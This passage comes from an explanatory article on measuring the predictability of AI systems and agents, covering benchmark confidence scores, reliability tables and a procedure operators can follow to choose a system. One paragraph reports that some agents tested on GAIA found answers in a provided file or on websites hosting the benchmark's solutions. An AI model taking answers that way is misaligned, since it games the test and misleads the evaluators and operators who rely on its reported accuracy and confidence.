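These numbers aren't directly comparable with PredictaBoard's 0.7. Both later tests mixed questions from about 20 benchmarks, so a predictor could raise its score a lot by recognising which benchmark a question came from. MMLU-Pro is a single benchmark whose questions vary less in difficulty. Zhou and colleagues' average also fell to 0.75 on benchmarks the predictor hadn't trained on. The later results suggest that predictors can do much better than PredictaBoard's baselines, but they don't show what coverage a current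 model would reach on MMLU-Pro at a 5 percent tolerance.

### What the agent reliability study measured

Rabanser and colleagues compared agents on predictability in a study of reliability that also covers consistency, robustness and safety. The first version appeared in February 2026 and tested 14 models, according to *New Paper*, an announcement in AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by two of the researchers. The final version covers 15, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

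The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used the 26 tasks without known errors. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. The study turned these ratings into three scores, where higher is better: AUROC, one minus ECE, and one minus the Brier score. The last is the overall predictability score.

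This also tests pairs, although the agent acts as its own predictor. The agent rates its confidence after finishing the work. A written answer can still be withheld if the rating is low, but if a customer-service agent has already issued a wrong refund, a low rating can only prompt someone to correct it.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the results averaged over both benchmarks. The table shows five of the 15 agents, by overall reliability rank. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists it as number 6. The last column, calculated from accuracy, gives the lowest possible predictability score for someone who always predicted the agent's success rate on each benchmark.

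| Rank | Accuracy | One minus ECE | AUROC | Predictability (one minus Brier) | Constant prediction, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 6 (GPT-5.5) | 71.1% | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 62.2% | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

Across all 15 agents, the correlation between predictability score and accuracy is 0.93. Much of this follows from how the score is calculated. If an agent says it is certain it succeeded after every task, its Brier score equals its error rate, so its predictability equals its accuracy. Its predictability would then rise with its accuracy, even though its stated confidence gives no information about which tasks it failed.

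Agent 3 comes close to this. It has the highest accuracy of the 15 agents and the third-highest predictability score, but its AUROC is tied for the lowest. Its confidence ratings would give an operator little help in deciding which results to check. At least 12 of the 15 agents, including agent 3, had a worse Brier score than each would have had by always predicting its own success rate.

AUROC rose much less clearly with accuracy; the correlation was 0.53, with a rough 95 percent interval from 0.02 to 0.82. AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 and did not improve steadily among the most accurate agents. The four agents above 74 percent accuracy had AUROCs of 0.75, 0.66, 0.65 and 0.54. The paper's AUROC formula gives no credit for ties, so if the software uses that formula, agents that often repeat the same confidence rating will score too low.

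Results on the separate benchmarks support a similar conclusion. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models. AUROC generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it showed no clear gain and fell for some of the newest models. These models had become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not at telling which tasks they had failed.

Some agents gave useful confidence ratings. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the top agent has 68.5 percent accuracy, an AUROC of 0.80 and a predictability score of 0.84, which corresponds to a Brier skill score of about 0.26. On τ-bench, however, for most agents, rejecting the least confident results worked no better than rejecting results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

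The τ-bench results are imprecise. If an agent fails on 5 of the 26 tasks and its true AUROC is 0.65, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.13 to 0.15. Running each task five times reduces this error only to the extent that the runs differ. So we can't conclude from these data that an agent's confidence is uninformative, and a difference of 0.1 between two agents on this benchmark is very weak evidence that their true AUROCs differ.

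The final version also fixed several leaks that could have distorted the GAIA results. Agents had access to a file that contained the right answer, and some visited websites that host the benchmark's solutions. An agent that copies an answer is likely to be both right and confident, so it could look more accurate and more predictable than it would be on an operator's own tasks.

### Objections and replies

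Rabanser and colleagues argue that two agents with equal accuracy can differ greatly if one fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks and the other fails on a different set in each run. They are responding to the objection that predictability is redundant because a sufficiently capable system would also be reliable. They accept this for a system that never fails, since it could correctly report certainty every time, but they say current agents are far from that point. Agents 1 and 3 support their response, because the less accurate of the two gives much better warnings.

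Another objection is that predictability isn't a property of the system at all. A system can look unpredictable because its predictor is poor, and a better predictor could change the ranking overnight. The evidence supports this, since the accuracy-rejection curve for GPT-4o in PredictaBoard varied substantially with the choice of predictor. Pacchiardi and colleagues define a system's unpredictability with this dependence built in. In simplified form, it is

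$$U=\min_{a\in F}\ \operatorname{mean}\,S\big(a(x),y\big),$$

where $F$ is the set of predictors allowed by a given budget and $S$ is a loss such as the squared error. A claim that a system is unpredictable therefore always refers to a particular set of predictors. This matters for a scientific claim about the system but less for an operator, who will use one particular pair and needs to know how that pair performs. It is also why a fair comparison has to give every candidate system the same choice of predictors and the same amount of training data.

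A more serious worry is that rewarding predictability could, depending on the score, reward obvious failure. Suppose half of the inputs are chemistry questions, and the developer of system X changes it so that it fails on all of them. A predictor can now assign a success probability of 0 to the chemistry questions and 0.9 to the rest.

| | X | X after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 45% |
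| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Brier skill score | 0 | 0.82 |
| Area under the accuracy-rejection curve | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Coverage at a 5% tolerance | 0% | 0% |
| Coverage at a 10% tolerance | 100% | 50% |

All three of the predictor's scores improve greatly, although the change only made the system worse. Winkler's score would also rise, from 0 to 0.83. Pacchiardi and colleagues use AUROC and Winkler's score to compare predictors for models of different accuracy, but neither score is safe for choosing the model.

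Coverage at a fixed tolerance doesn't have this weakness. Turning right answers into wrong ones can't lower the error rate of any set of accepted inputs, so it can't increase the coverage that the best possible rule can reach. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve also falls in the example. Reporting coverage is important for the same reason when an evaluator gives credit for asking for help. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count a system as behaving reliably when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. By that standard alone, a system that passed every case to a person could look perfectly reliable.

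System Y rejects 25 percent of its inputs, so someone has to answer them or explain to users why they went unanswered. If a reviewer answers them, the final accuracy is 73.5 percent plus a quarter of the reviewer's accuracy on these inputs. This is higher than X's accuracy alone only if the reviewer gets more than 66 percent of them right. That may be difficult, because the inputs that Y fails on are often hard for people too. Using a reviewer also adds a labor cost that X alone doesn't have.

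PredictaBoard's scores don't include a penalty for rejecting an input. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered scores that do, but left them out because the right penalty depends on the application, which makes such scores hard to standardize. An operator who knows the application can add a suitable penalty.

Sometimes it is best to use both systems. Since nobody can foresee X's failures, X should be right on 90 percent of the inputs that Y rejects, as on the rest. If Y answers the 75 inputs marked safe and X answers the other 25, they make 1.5 and 2.5 errors respectively, for a total error rate of 4 percent. Together they can answer every input within the 5 percent tolerance, while Y alone can answer about three quarters and X alone can answer none. A real system X would probably do somewhat worse on inputs that Y finds hard, but it could be wrong on up to 14 percent of them before the total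 exceeded 5 percent. The people whose questions go to X face a higher error rate, so this approach doesn't work if the tolerance has to hold for them separately.

PredictaBoard's coverage figures are somewhat too high because it sets each threshold on the same test questions it uses to measure coverage. Reporting the best few of 492 pairs inflates the figures further, since luck helps decide which pairs come out on top. Coverage was still close to zero at strict tolerances, which strengthens the negative result, but these biases weaken any claim that one leading pair is better than another.

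### A procedure for choosing

Predictability should count in a purchase to the extent that it lets the operator do more work within the error limit, or do the same work at a lower total cost. A high AUROC has no value of its own. If the most accurate system already meets the limit on every kind of input, the operator can accept everything and choose on accuracy and price. Otherwise, this procedure compares the candidates fairly:

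1. Write down what counts as a failure, which inputs the system will receive, and the error limit or the relative cost of a wrong answer, before seeing any results. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim means little without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence.

2. Run every candidate on the same sample of the operator's own inputs, in the exact form that will go into use. Small technical changes matter. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, found that merging or compressing their models changed 0.4 to 1.1 percent of the decisions while accuracy stayed the same. Check that agents can't find the answers in files or online.

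3. Build predictors for each candidate by the same methods and with the same number of graded examples. Include the system's own confidence if it will be available in time to stop a wrong answer. Choose the best predictor for each candidate on validation data, and compare it with a constant prediction.

4. Set a threshold for each pair on a separate calibration set, using a method that guarantees the error rate. For a pair like Y, whose accepted answers are wrong 2 percent of the time, about 280 graded inputs would include some 210 accepted ones. That gives roughly a three-in-four chance of certifying a 5 percent limit at 95 percent confidence for one threshold fixed in advance. X would almost certainly fail the same test.

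5. Measure coverage and selective risk on the final test set, with a confidence interval for the difference in coverage between candidates. Repeat this for a stricter and a looser limit, since the order of the candidates may change.

6. Score the whole arrangement, including whatever happens to rejected inputs. Count the remaining errors, the cost of the runs and the reviewers' time, and try combinations of candidates if more than one is affordable.

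7. Look at coverage and errors separately for each important kind of input and group of users. A system with 75 percent coverage overall may reject nearly everything in one language. Averages can hide calibration problems as well. When Yan and Guo corrected all their model's probabilities with a single temperature, calibration improved overall but got worse in some subject areas.

8. Repeat the test when the model, prompt, tools or workflow changes. Pan and colleagues point out that evidence from an earlier configuration may no longer be valid. The new version may need a new predictor as well as a new threshold, so a small gain in accuracy can come with a temporary loss of coverage.

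If two candidates are still close, the operator can run both for a while on real inputs and have reviewers grade a random sample of the answers. This costs more than running another benchmark, but it tests them on the inputs they will receive.
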